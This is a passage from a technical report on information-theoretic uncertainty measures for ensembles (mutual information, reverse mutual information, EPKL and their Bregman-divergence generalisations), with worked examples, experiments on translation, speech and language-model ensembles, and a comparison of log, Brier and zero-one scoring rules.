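Each factor also depends on the input. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the token log probabilities, which each model computes as it processes the sentence.

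The average prediction can now be either the average of the models' probabilities for whole sentences or the product of their average next-token probabilities at each step. Suppose one model always translates a greeting as "good morning" and another always as "hello there". Averaging whole sentences gives each translation 50%. Averaging token by token also starts with "good" half the time, but the second model's probabilities still count after "good", a word it would never have produced, so "good there" may get some probability. Malinin and Gales considered both averages. Translation systems that use an ensemble commonly average token by token.

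RMI suits this setting because its outcomes follow the average. One can let the average write S sentences, ask each model how probable it finds them, and compute

RMI ≈ mean over sentences of [log p̄(y) − mean over w of log p_w(y)]

Suppose a sentence has log probabilities of −12.2, −12.6 and −14.2 under three models. The mean of these is −13.0 and the log of the mean probability is −12.71, so the sentence contributes the difference, 0.29. With either kind of average, no sentence can contribute a negative amount, because the log of a mean is never below the mean of the logs. The mean of −log p̄(y) over the same sentences estimates the entropy of the average, and adding this to the mean contribution gives an estimate of total uncertainty.

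MI is an expectation over sentences drawn from the individual models, so sentences drawn from the average cannot be used directly to estimate it. They can be weighted by p_w(y)/p̄(y), but over a long sentence this ratio is a product of many factors and can vary widely. Each model can instead generate its own sentences, but this takes more compute and does not use the output that the system actually produced. EPKL has the same problem because it contains the expected entropy of the individual models. Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) give this practical difference as their reason for introducing RMI. The problem is smaller for whole-sentence averaging, where one can sample from the average by picking a model at random and having it generate the entire sentence. Recording which model generated each sentence also provides the samples that MI requires.

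#### Adding up the tokens

There is another way to use the chain rule. At each position in a sentence, every model gives probabilities for all 40,000 possible next tokens, so one can compute MI, RMI and EPKL exactly for that position and add up the results. These token scores are useful in themselves, for instance to mark the doubtful words in a translation. For a whole sentence, the KL divergence obeys

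KL(p̄ || p_w) = expected sum over positions of KL(p̄ || p_w) for the next token

provided the sentences come from the first argument, here p̄. Adding up token RMI over sentences written by the average therefore gives the sentence's RMI, on average over those sentences. For MI, the first argument is p_w, and the sum over the same sentences is in general only a rough substitute.

The substitute can be far off. For example, two models might write strings of a's and b's, choosing each letter independently, with one choosing "a" 60% of the time and the other 40%. The MI for a single letter is 0.020, so the total for a 100-letter string is 2.01. But the MI of the whole string, computed by averaging the models' whole-string probabilities, is at most log 2, or 0.693, because the most one can learn from the string is which model wrote it. The sum is too high because it treats the models as equally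 likely at every position, even though the earlier letters are evidence about which one wrote the string.

EPKL for the same string is 4.05, so RMI, which is EPKL minus MI, is at least 3.36. Both continue to grow with length, while MI stays near its limit once the string is long enough to identify which model generated it. With ten models, MI would approach 2.303 for any long text on which their predictions differ enough to tell them apart, whether or not the text resembles the training data. This is a second reason to prefer RMI for whole sequences, besides its being easy to estimate. However, long sentences get high RMI and EPKL scores merely for being long, so researchers usually divide by the number of tokens.

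### The translation and speech experiments

Malinin and Gales tested the measures on translation and speech recognition systems that were standard at the time. For translation, they trained ensembles of ten large Transformer models on two public datasets, WMT'14 English–French and WMT'17 English–German. For speech recognition, they trained six models on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. They compared measures of total uncertainty with MI, EPKL and RMI, both for detecting errors and for detecting inputs from outside the training domain.

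Computing the measures from random samples would have been slow and noisy. Such systems normally use beam search, which keeps a short list of the most probable partial outputs during generation. Malinin and Gales reused the finished outputs on that list and weighted them by probability. These estimates take little compute, but they leave out every output not on the list, so they are biased, unlike estimates from random sampling.

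Measures of disagreement detected errors less well than measures of total uncertainty, as one would expect. An output can be wrong because the source sentence is ambiguous or the recording is unclear, and models that are all uncertain in the same way will not disagree. RMI leaves out this shared uncertainty, while the entropy of the average prediction and the log probability of the chosen output both include it.

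The OOD tests for translation used four kinds of input: English sentences with their tokens shuffled, transcripts of speech, and German and French sentences given to a system that expected English. The models tended to copy the German and French sentences to the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore lower for these sentences than for ordinary English, so using it to detect them gave an AUROC below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The models still disagreed enough for the divergence measures, including RMI, to detect these sentences. In speech recognition, where there was no comparable copying, measuring disagreement helped much less.

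So RMI helped most where the models' confidence had become misleading. This is good evidence that measuring disagreement is useful, but weaker evidence for RMI in particular, because MI and EPKL also respond to disagreement. The result also covers only one kind of failure in translation models from 2020, so we can infer little from it about how often current systems would copy a foreign sentence.

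Two later papers tested ways to train one model to imitate an ensemble. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) used the four translation shifts again, with models trained on WMT'17 English–German, and averaged its results over five random seeds. It found a much larger gap in OOD detection performance between total and epistemic uncertainty than in its image experiments. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) mentions RMI and EPKL as alternatives but uses only MI "for the sake of simplicity". RMI's advantage in estimation evidently did not make it the default, even for sequences.

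### Ensembles of language models

Large language models are also autoregressive, so the same formulas apply. Obtaining the sampled models is difficult because training even one more large model is expensive. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists the substitutes researchers use: several small sets of extra weights on one shared model, a probability distribution over such extra weights, several rewordings of the question, or several sets of examples in the prompt. Varying the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it measures how much the answer depends on the prompt rather than uncertainty about which model is right.

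The extra weights usually come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a trained model and adds the product of two much smaller matrices to its weight matrices. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) treats K such adapters as posterior samples. It computes MI at every token from their K sets of probabilities, then scores a whole response by the mean MI of the 7% of tokens with the highest MI. Most tokens are easy to predict, so a mean over all of them would obscure the few places where the adapters disagree.

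How much of the disagreement between independently trained models do such adapters preserve? *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* measured this with a family of small models that predict text character by character. Some ensembles consisted of models trained separately from the start. In others, the members shared the first part of their training and then continued on the same data in different orders. The fitted law for the share of disagreement lost is

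share lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

If the models separate halfway through training, they lose about 63% of the disagreement. If they separate with a tenth of the training left, the law predicts a loss of about 82%. Pairs of LoRA adapters added to a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through training disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as fully trained branches from that checkpoint. By the fitted law, those branches had already lost about 70%, so the adapters retained roughly 8 to 15% of the disagreement between independent models.

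The loss of disagreement may be uneven across inputs, which could change how they are ranked and therefore the AUROC. A uniform loss would leave AUROC unchanged, since AUROC ignores scale. Adapters share everything the base model learned, including its mistakes, and they cannot disagree about an input when the shared weights determine the answer. The paper's experiments examine how much the adapters disagree and do not show how well LoRA ensembles detect unfamiliar text.

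#### Disagreement and model size

The same paper compares MI with a close relative of RMI. Its "geometric spread" is the mean KL divergence to the models from their geometric average, which one obtains by averaging log probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to 1. The exact relation is

RMI = geometric spread + KL(p̄ || geometric average)

so the spread can never exceed RMI. For two models that put 50% and 99% on "cat", the spread is 0.256, RMI is 0.370 and MI is 0.193. The paper prefers the spread because it equals the reduction in log loss from using the geometric average instead of a randomly chosen member. MI has no such direct link to the loss.

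Across 72 comparisons of public models on web text from August 2026, the spread shrank slowly as models grew, in proportion to a power of the number of parameters. The exponent was between −0.118 and −0.200 depending on the model family, so a model with ten times as many parameters has 24 to 37% less spread. MI followed a similar trend. This is expected if the models' predictions are usually close together, because all these measures then agree apart from a constant factor. The similarity also means that averages over ordinary text are poorly suited to finding differences between the measures.

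Specialised text (chess games, chemical formulas, sheet music in a text notation and computer-checked proofs) produced more disagreement than ordinary text, with a spread that could be several times higher. In this respect the measure behaves as an OOD detector should, but some of these materials may well have been in the training data, and the paper reports no AUROC for telling them apart from ordinary text.

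The paper does include a test of ranking, which estimates how far a model is from the truth on each passage by its KL divergence from a much larger reference model, such as Qwen2.5-72B for the smaller Qwen models. Among the larger public models, the spread predicted this distance better than the entropy of a single model did. Because the test treats the reference as the truth, it misses any mistake that the reference shares with the smaller models. The paper makes a related point about all ensembles, that disagreement between members does not reveal errors they all share. Its estimates suggest that disagreement reveals a larger share of the error as models get larger, but how fast this share grows depends on an uncertain estimate of the loss that no model could avoid.

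#### Cheaper substitutes

Several groups try to avoid running many large models. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) estimates a large model's epistemic uncertainty with small draft models. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) starts from MI as an expected divergence between posterior samples and looks for a replacement inside a single model. Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The paper uses disagreement among the experts as a sign that an answer may be invented, which requires only one forward pass. However, experts in one network learn together to divide the work, so they are not alternative explanations of the training data the way posterior samples are meant to be.

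Commercial models often reveal only their text, with no probabilities from which to compute a KL divergence. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore compare the meaning of answers. They begin with the pairwise idea behind EPKL, but for one fixed model compared with several others, and replace the divergence with

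mean similarity among the model's own answers − mean similarity between its answers and those of other models

The similarity score could be the cosine between numerical representations of two answers. A model gets a high score if it gives the same answer every time while other models give different ones.

Because this quantity uses similarity, it is not sensitive to near-zero probabilities as a KL divergence is, but it can be negative, which a KL divergence cannot. Suppose one model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, another always answers A, and two answers count as similar only if they are identical. The first model's similarity to itself is 0.52 and its similarity to the second is 0.60, so its score is −0.08. The KL divergence from the first model to the second is infinite, because the second never answers B.

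Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models from different developers, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, on ten tasks, including question answering, translation, summarisation and mathematics. A larger language model judged whether each answer was correct. To keep the comparison fair, they drew two answers from each of the five models for the combined measure, and ten answers from one model for the usual measure of self-consistency. Adding disagreement between models to a model's own inconsistency improved both selective prediction and the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones.

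The gain came mainly from detecting confident mistakes. Among the 5% of answers where a model was most self-consistent, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This difference shrank as the model's own answers became more varied. Disagreement was most informative for tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. On open-ended tasks, two good models can write quite different answers, and a measure based on similarity of meaning will count some of that variety as uncertainty about which model is right.

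## What each measure assumes about the true model

MI, RMI and EPKL compare sampled models with one another or with their average because nobody knows the true model, the one whose class probabilities generate the labels. Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) begin with the measure they would use if they did know it. Write p_pred for the class probabilities of the predicting model, the model whose output the user acts on, and p_true for those of the true model. Their total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two:

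CE(p_pred, p_true) = H(p_pred) + KL(p_pred || p_true)

The entropy is the aleatoric part and the divergence is the epistemic part.

Aleatoric uncertainty here is a property of the predicting model, not of the world. A network that puts 95% on "cat" for the pigeon has an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.199, regardless of the true model. Epistemic uncertainty is the additional uncertainty from predicting with this network instead of the true model.

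To evaluate the formula, one must choose which model predicts and what to substitute for p_true. Schweighofer and colleagues consider three options for each choice.

### Nine measures from two choices

The predicting model can be (1) a fixed model, such as a network downloaded from the internet, (2) the average of the sampled models, or (3) a new sample drawn for every input. Few people would choose the third option, since drawing a new sample each time is on average no more accurate than keeping the same one, but it also covers someone who will use a single model and has not yet chosen it.

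The true model can be replaced by one reference model, by the average, or by each sample in turn, in which case we average the resulting divergences. The table gives the epistemic part for all nine combinations. Its numbers are for the pigeon, using a fixed model w that gives "cat" a probability of 95% and a reference model v that gives it 10%.

| Predicting model | Stand-in: reference model v | Stand-in: the average | Stand-in: each sample |
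|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model w | Divergence from w to v: 1.994 | Divergence from w to the average: 0.495 | Mean divergence from w to the samples: 1.031 |
| The average | Divergence from the average to v: 0.511 | Zero | RMI: 0.536 |
| A fresh sample | Mean divergence from the samples to v: 0.856 | MI: 0.345 | EPKL: 0.882 |

If we predict with the average and also assume it is the true model, the epistemic uncertainty is zero, because the average does not diverge from itself. The total uncertainty is then the entropy of the average.

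For any given stand-in, the total uncertainty is the same whether the average or a fresh sample predicts, because cross-entropy is linear in its first argument. Only the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty changes. With the average as the stand-in, the pigeon's total is 0.693 in both cases. All of it is aleatoric if the average predicts, but if a fresh sample predicts, 0.348 is aleatoric and the remaining 0.345, which is MI, is epistemic.

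Alamri and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own decomposition. Disagreement between ensemble members is epistemic for someone who will deploy one member without knowing which, but it is part of the model's entropy for someone who deploys the whole ensemble as one model. They also treat disagreement as useful diversity, because it appears with a minus sign when they average over possible training sets. However, the ensemble's entropy in that equation contains the same term with a plus sign, so the two cancel and diversity does not lower the total.

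### Measures for one fixed model

The mean divergence from a fixed model to the samples comes from Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*. Their example is an epidemic in which early case counts are compatible with a range of infection rates, and each rate gives a different forecast of the number of people infected on a later date. A forecaster who has not chosen a rate wants to know how much the forecasts vary across all plausible rates. A health department that already uses a model with one rate wants to know how far its forecast is from those of the other plausible models, any of which might be the true one.

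The two questions can have very different answers for the same input. Suppose nine of ten sampled models assign 90% probability to "cat" and the tenth assigns it 10%. EPKL for the whole group is 0.316. The mean divergence from one of the nine to all the samples is 0.176, while for the tenth it is 1.582. Someone who has deployed the tenth model should be much more worried about this input than EPKL suggests.

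A single reference model is usually a poor approximation of the truth, but it is the natural choice in some settings. In speculative decoding, a small language model drafts text and a large one checks it, so the large model serves as the truth. The reference can also be a competitor's model or the previous version of one's own. The divergence then measures how much the predictions differ from that model's, which need not indicate how far they are from the truth.

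### The 2023 argument against mutual information

In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer and colleagues argued that MI rests on a mistake about the true model. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The epistemic uncertainty of a selected model is its mismatch with the true model, KL(p_w || p_true).
2. MI is the mean of KL(p_w || p̄), which has the same form with the average in place of the true model.
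3. MI therefore measures epistemic uncertainty correctly only if the average equals the true model's prediction.
4. In general it does not. Any plausible model could be the true one, and perhaps none of them predicts the average.
5. The remedy is to put each plausible model in place of the true one, weighted by its posterior probability. This gives EPKL, and RMI is the part that MI leaves out.

A machine from the paper's appendix illustrates the fourth premise. It lights up either red or green when someone presses its button. Suppose we know that it always shows the same colour, but we have never seen it light up. The two plausible models are "always red" and "always green". Their average gives each colour a 50% chance, which we know is wrong.

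In this case, MI is 0.693 and EPKL is infinite. Schweighofer and colleagues consider infinity the right value, because someone who chose "always green" and then saw red would have given zero probability to what happened. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum before the button is pressed, even though a single press removes all the uncertainty.

MI is at its maximum too, so the example does not show that MI misses the most uncertain state. Both measures are lower, by different amounts, when every chance of green is equally likely (0.193 for MI and 0.5 for EPKL). The infinite loss occurs only if the forecaster commits to a colour. Someone who forecasts 50% for each colour loses 0.693 on the first press and nothing afterwards.

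The appendix also shows three beliefs with the same average, expected entropy and MI but different EPKL. This is a weaker point against MI, because any single measure, including EPKL, has the same value for some beliefs that differ.

### In defence of the average

Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) mention two advantages of using the average prediction as the stand-in for the true one. It often works well in practice for flexible models such as neural networks, and it keeps MI finite, while RMI and EPKL can be infinite. Finite scores matter for ranking because two inputs with infinite scores are tied, even if the models disagree much more often about one than about the other. Schweighofer and colleagues still object that even a perfectly computed average need not approach the true prediction.

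There is a further defence, which does not require the average to be close to the truth. For any forecast q,

mean over w of KL(p_w || q) = MI + KL(p̄ || q)

If each sampled model may be the true one, the left side is the extra log loss we should expect from forecasting q. It reaches its minimum, MI, when q is the average. The average is therefore the best single forecast for someone who does not know which model is true, even when no plausible model agrees with it. With the coloured lights, forecasting 50% gives a log loss of 0.693 whichever colour appears. Forecasting 90% green gives a log loss of 0.105 if the light is green and 2.303 if it is red, or 1.204 on average.

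In this defence the average is the prediction and each sample is a possible truth, which reverses the roles in the 2023 argument.

### The same numbers with the true model first

Kotelevskii and Panov build their whole framework in this order, and Kotelevskii, Kondratyev and colleagues (2025), in *From Risk to Uncertainty*, published a later version of it. They begin with the expected log loss on an input when the labels follow the true probabilities:

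CE(p_true, p_pred) = H(p_true) + KL(p_true || p_pred)

They call the divergence the excess risk and estimate it by replacing each of the two unknowns with either the average or every sample in turn. The four combinations give MI, RMI, EPKL and zero, as before, but with the meanings of MI and RMI swapped.

| Measure | Predicting model first (Schweighofer and colleagues) | True model first (Kotelevskii and Panov) |
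|---|---|---|
| MI | A sample predicts and the average stands in for the truth | The average predicts and each sample may be true |
| RMI | The average predicts and each sample may be true | A sample predicts and the average stands in for the truth |
| EPKL | A sample predicts and each sample may be true | A sample predicts and each sample may be true |

The split into aleatoric and epistemic parts has the same form for both orders of the divergence. The aleatoric part is the entropy of the divergence's first argument, which is the expected entropy for MI and the entropy of the average distribution for RMI.

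If the true model comes first in the KL divergence, the 2023 argument would count against RMI, because RMI then treats the average as the true model. In the coloured lights example, MI is the loss of a forecaster who says 50% when the machine is deterministic, and RMI is the loss of a forecaster who commits to one colour when the machine is random.

For a single fixed model, the order of the arguments in the KL divergence changes both its value and its meaning. The table shows both orders for the pigeon, with each sample in turn treated as the true model.

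| Fixed model's probability of "cat" | Predicting model first | True model first |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.031 | 1.175 |
| 90% | 0.905 | 0.856 |
| 50% | 0.536 | 0.345 |

Both columns average to 0.882, the EPKL, over the five models. (The models that put 10% and 5% on "cat" have the same values as those that put 90% and 95% on it.) Kotelevskii and Panov show that the values with the true model first have two parts:

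mean over v of KL(p_v || p_w) = MI + KL(p̄ || p_w)

MI is the extra loss from not knowing which model is true, and no choice of predicting model can avoid it. The other term is the extra loss from predicting with w instead of the average. Averaged over w, this term is RMI. Kotelevskii and Panov conclude that MI is only a part of the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. That is right when predicting with a single network, but when predicting with the average, the second term is zero and MI is the whole estimate.

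### What "MI assumes the average is true" can mean

The claim is correct about one use of MI. Suppose a sampled model predicts, and we want its mean divergence to the true probabilities p, with the predicting model first. Putting p in place of q in the earlier identity gives

mean over w of KL(p_w || p) = MI + KL(p̄ || p)

Reporting MI as this divergence leaves out KL(p̄ || p), which is zero only if the average p̄ equals the true distribution p. MI can therefore be too low but never too high. Alamri and colleagues similarly note that defining total uncertainty as expected entropy plus MI omits the same term from the expected loss.

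EPKL replaces the missing term with its mean over the samples, which is RMI. If the posterior is right, EPKL is therefore right on average, though not necessarily for a particular true model. We can see this with the five models from the pigeon example if we assume the input does have true probabilities for "cat" and "dog". If the true probability of "cat" is 50%, the mean divergence is 0.345, so MI is exact and EPKL is far too high at 0.882. If the true probability is 95%, the mean divergence is 1.175 and both measures are too low, MI by much more.

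MI itself, however, does not assume that the average is true. The same 0.345 is the expected extra loss of the average prediction when any of the five models may be true. It is also the expected information that a label gives about which model is right. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* describes MI as the reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the model's parameters, and points out that this requires treating the parameters as random. In these derivations, the truth is one of the plausible models, as the 2023 argument says it should be, and the average need not be one of them.

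So whether the criticism applies depends on what the user does with the models. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* similarly argues that a measure of uncertainty should be derived from a decision and its loss. If the user predicts with one randomly chosen network, EPKL is the natural measure whichever model comes first in the KL divergence, and MI is too small. If the user predicts with the average, RMI is the natural measure when the predicting model comes first, and MI is when the true model does.

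### Reasons for each order

Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) put the predicting model first because the true model is not available. They think it makes more sense to start from the uncertainty of the model in use and add its mismatch with the true model than to start from the true model's uncertainty. The aleatoric part then requires no guess about the true model, and users can choose the measure that matches the model they predict with.

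Alamri and colleagues also put the true model second, for a different reason. They say the loss measures how correct a model is when the true model comes first, and how realistic it is when the true model comes second. With the true model second, the loss is high when a model gives substantial probability to something that almost never happens, which they liken to hallucination. The decomposition in this order also gives MI and expected entropy directly, for any true probabilities. With the true model first, the same kind of decomposition is centred on the geometric average, and the disagreement term is the geometric spread.

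But the direction that is sensitive to unrealistic predictions is less sensitive to overconfidence. If a model predicts probabilities of 99% and 1% when the true probabilities are 50% and 50%, the divergence is 0.637 with the predicting model first and 1.614 with the true model first. People usually worry that a network will be too confident on unfamiliar inputs, and this is a reason to put the true model first.

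Kotelevskii and Panov put the true model first because they see risk as the natural way to express a model's error. Labels come from the world, so with this order the total is the log loss that the user will actually incur on average, and the epistemic part is the loss that a perfect model would avoid. If the predicting model comes first, the labels are drawn from the model and the true probabilities are treated as the forecast, which gives a loss that nobody incurs. Putting the true model first is therefore better for a user who wants to know how much loss to expect from relying on a prediction.

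MI may not always be the best estimate of the true excess risk. Kotelevskii and Panov point out that none of their estimates is an upper or lower bound on it. Which estimate is closest depends partly on whether the estimate of total risk is too high or too low, which is unknown for any particular input.

They are more confident about the aleatoric part and argue that expected entropy is an upper bound on the true entropy, tighter than the entropy of the average prediction. But they wrongly assume that no model's prediction can have less entropy than the truth. In an example by Wimmer and colleagues, expected entropy can fall on either side of the true value, which contradicts the claimed bound.

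### What both orders take for granted

Treating the samples as possible true models requires assuming that the true model is in the model class, meaning that some setting of the weights gives the true class probabilities for every input. Schweighofer and colleagues call this assumption common and often necessary. Kotelevskii and Panov consider it mild for neural networks because these can represent any function.

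Flexibility does not help with the pigeon, however, because a photograph that shows neither a cat nor a dog has no true probabilities of "cat" and "dog" for any setting of the weights to match. Kotelevskii and Panov list this among the limitations of their framework and call the true distribution "vague" for such inputs. A blurred photograph of a cat is unusual but still has a meaningful answer, so the divergence from the truth is well defined. For a pigeon the divergence is undefined in either order, and a high score means only that the models disagree. The decomposition by Alamri and colleagues does not require the true model to be in the class, but its term for the distance between the average and the truth still cannot be computed.

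A less obvious assumption is that the same samples serve both as predicting models and as possible truths. Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) note that in practice people often choose models for averaging by their accuracy on validation data, but want a diverse set when looking for possible truths. With two different sets, several of the relations between the measures no longer hold. Let the predicting models have the average p̄ and the possible truths have the average q̄. The mean divergence between the two sets is

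mean over w, v of KL(p_w || q_v) = MI of the predicting models + mean over v of KL(p̄ || q_v)

and the last term is not the RMI of either set. The cell that was zero becomes KL(p̄ || q̄), which is positive unless the two averages happen to be equal. It can even be infinite, if none of the possible truths gives any probability to a class that the predicting models consider possible. The average is then no longer guaranteed to keep the measures finite.

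Finally, the samples have to represent the plausible models. Schweighofer and colleagues argue in *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* that deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout often fail to do this and so underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Gradient descent starts with the input features most strongly correlated with the labels, because using them reduces the error fastest. Separate training runs therefore tend to find models that rely on the same features. In one small example, some models that could fit the training data well assigned a test point to a particular class, but neither method found one of these models.

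Even perfect posterior sampling can miss models that add noticeably to the expected divergence. Suppose a group of models has a total posterior probability of 1%, and each has a divergence of 10 from the deployed model. The group adds 0.1 to the expected divergence, but ten independent samples will include none of its members about 90% of the time. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore search, for each test input, for "adversarial models", which explain the training data about as well as the deployed model but make a different prediction for that input. Because this search doesn't sample from the posterior in the ordinary way, the calculation has to weight the models to correct for how they were selected.

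A better search does not help if training removes the disagreement. Young proves that even training with the correct incentives for predicting labels can destroy an ensemble's epistemic signal.

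## The same measures built from other scoring rules

MI, RMI and EPKL all use log loss to penalize wrong forecasts. Replacing it with another loss gives different versions of the three measures. With the Brier score, all three versions always rank inputs in the same order.

### From a loss to a divergence

A scoring rule is a loss that depends on the forecast q and on the outcome y that occurs. Write L(p, q) for the expected loss when outcomes follow p. The rule is proper if no forecast does better than the true probabilities:

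L(p, p) ≤ L(p, q) for every q

A scoring rule is strictly proper if every forecast other than the true distribution has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards to maximise. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work treats them as losses, and this report does the same.

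Some natural-looking losses are not proper. One is the linear score, under which a forecaster loses 1 − q(y). If the true chance of "cat" is 70%, forecasting 70% loses 0.42 on average, while forecasting 100% loses only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

Every proper rule splits the expected loss in two, as log loss does:

L(p, q) = H(p) + D(p || q)

Here H(p) is L(p, p), the loss that remains even with the right forecast, and D(p || q) is the extra loss from forecasting q instead of p. For log loss these are the Shannon entropy and the KL divergence. The first argument of D is the distribution that outcomes follow, as in Kotelevskii and Panov.

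D is a Bregman divergence, for a geometric reason. Let G(p) = −H(p), and fix a forecast q. The expected loss L(p, q) is an average of the losses for each outcome, weighted by p(y), so its graph as p varies is a flat plane. The plane −L(p, q) touches the graph of G at p = q and, because the rule is proper, never rises above it. A surface with such a plane beneath every point is convex, like a bowl. D(p || q) is the height of the bowl at p above the plane that touches it at q:

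D(p || q) = G(p) − G(q) − Σ G′_y(q) × [p(y) − q(y)]

where G′_y(q) is the slope of G at q in the direction of class y. Gneiting and Raftery also prove the converse, that a convex function yields a proper scoring rule and a strictly convex one, with no flat stretches, yields a strictly proper rule.

### Three general measures

Kotelevskii and Panov put D in place of the KL divergence and obtain three general measures:

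Bregman information = mean over w of D(p_w || p̄)

reverse Bregman information = mean over w of D(p̄ || p_w)

expected pairwise Bregman divergence = mean over w and v of D(p_w || p_v)

Under log loss, these measures are MI, RMI and EPKL. The pairwise measure is the sum of the other two for every scoring rule, because the proof for EPKL uses only the fact that cross-entropy is linear in its first argument, and L(p, q) is always linear in p.

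Bregman information has a simpler form. Setting q = p̄ in the formula for D and averaging over the models gives

mean of G(p_w) − G(p̄) − Σ G′_y(p̄) × mean of [p_w(y) − p̄(y)]

The models' deviations from their own average cancel, so the last term is zero and

Bregman information = mean of G(p_w) − G(p̄)

By Jensen's inequality, the mean of a convex function is at least the function of the mean, and Bregman information is the gap between the two. Since G is −H, Bregman information is also the entropy of the average minus the expected entropy, which is the same form as MI.

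*Clustering with Bregman Divergences* (Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues, 2005) introduced the name Bregman information for the smallest possible mean divergence from a group of data points to a single point representing them. The best representative is the ordinary mean for every Bregman divergence, and among smooth measures of distortion only Bregman divergences have this property. The argument that the average is the best single forecast therefore holds under any strictly proper scoring rule, not only log loss.

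Reverse Bregman information does not have this property in general. Under log loss, for example, the geometric average has a smaller mean divergence to the models than the ordinary average does.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. A forecast of 95% "cat" loses 0.005 if the animal is a cat and 1.805 if it is a dog. No forecast can lose more than 2, whereas log loss has no limit. The entropy and the divergence are

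H(p) = 1 − Σ p(y)²

D(p || q) = Σ [p(y) − q(y)]²

The entropy, also called the Gini impurity, is the probability that a guess drawn at random from p is wrong. The divergence is a squared distance, so swapping p and q leaves it unchanged. The first two measures are therefore equal, and each is the variance of the models' probabilities added up over the classes:

Bregman information = reverse Bregman information = Σ Var[p_w(y)]

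The pairwise measure is their sum, so it is exactly twice as large.

For the pigeon, the five models' squared distances from the average are 0.405, 0.320, 0, 0.320 and 0.405, with a mean of 0.290. The entropy form also gives 0.500 − 0.210 = 0.290. The squared distance between two different models ranges from 0.005 (95% against 90%) to 1.620 (95% against 5%), and the mean over all 25 pairs is 0.580.

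Under the Brier score, all three measures therefore rank inputs identically, so they have the same AUROC on every test. The choice of what stands in for the true model, which distinguishes MI from RMI and EPKL, changes only the scale of the measure. The models and the averaging are the same as before, so the disagreement among MI, RMI and EPKL must come from the asymmetry of the KL divergence.

Measures of total uncertainty can still differ under the Brier score. One version adds the variance to the expected entropy once and the other adds it twice, so the second gives disagreement more weight relative to noise.

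The Brier measures also react much less to near-zero probabilities. In the earlier example, RMI more than doubles when one of five models lowers its probability of "dog" from one in a thousand to one in a million, but the Brier version of Bregman information rises only from 0.0797 to 0.0800.

Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result by Savage that, with two classes, a symmetric divergence derived from a proper scoring rule must be a linear function of the squared difference in probability. Any such divergence is therefore a rescaled Brier divergence.

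### Where the asymmetry of log loss comes from

Another result that Gneiting and Raftery review, due to Schervish, represents two-class proper scoring rules as weighted mixtures of simple decisions. In each decision, someone treats the animal as a cat if the probability of "cat" exceeds a threshold c, which depends on the relative costs of the two possible mistakes. Forecasting q when the truth is p leads to the wrong action only for thresholds between p and q, and the expected cost of the mistake is proportional to the distance from the threshold to p. The divergence adds up these costs:

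D(p || q) = ∫ |p − c| × weight(c) dc, over thresholds c between p and q

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so swapping p and q makes no difference. Log loss gives a threshold c the weight 1/[c(1 − c)], which grows without limit near 0 and 1. When the forecast is extreme and the truth is an even split, the heavily weighted thresholds lie far from the truth, so mistakes there add a large loss. When the roles are reversed, those thresholds lie close to the truth and mistakes add only a small loss. The divergence from an undecided average to a confident model is therefore larger than the reverse, so RMI exceeds MI for the pigeon.

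### The zero-one score

The zero-one score puts all its weight on the threshold of 50%. A forecast loses nothing if its most probable class occurs and 1 otherwise, so the expected loss is the error rate. Its entropy and divergence are

H(p) = 1 − largest p(y)

D(p || q) = largest p(y) − p(the top class of q)

The score is proper because a forecast of the true probabilities always has the right top class, but it is not strictly proper because any other forecast with the same top class does equally well. If the true chance of "cat" is 70%, forecasts of 51%, 70% and 99% all have an expected loss of 0.30. The bowl has a flat side for each top class, so a plane that touches it at one of these forecasts touches it at all of them.

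Kotelevskii and Panov list the zero-one score among their strictly proper rules, but Gneiting and Raftery correctly classify it as proper but not strictly proper. They also say its divergence is not a true Bregman divergence, because G has corners and is not strictly convex. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a broader definition for two classes that allows any convex function, provided one chooses a slope at each corner. For the zero-one score, the corner is at 50%, where the two classes tie, so choosing a slope there means choosing how to break ties. Either way, the pairwise measure is the sum of the other two.

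All three zero-one measures are zero whenever every model favours the same class. Suppose three models give "cat" 55%, 75% and 99%. MI is 0.112 and the Brier version of Bregman information is 0.065, but the zero-one version is 0. Hofman and colleagues point out that when the score is zero, there can still be considerable uncertainty about how confident to be and about the less likely classes. This uncertainty may not matter to a user who acts only on the top class. The zero-one version of Bregman information is the expected fall in the error rate from learning which model is true, and learning this changes nothing if all the models favour the same class. However, the measure can't rank inputs on which the models agree about the top class, because they all score 0.

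The table compares five scoring rules on the pigeon. The rules use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Scoring rule | Bregman information | Reverse Bregman information | Expected pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.345 | 0.536 | 0.882 |
| Brier | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.580 |
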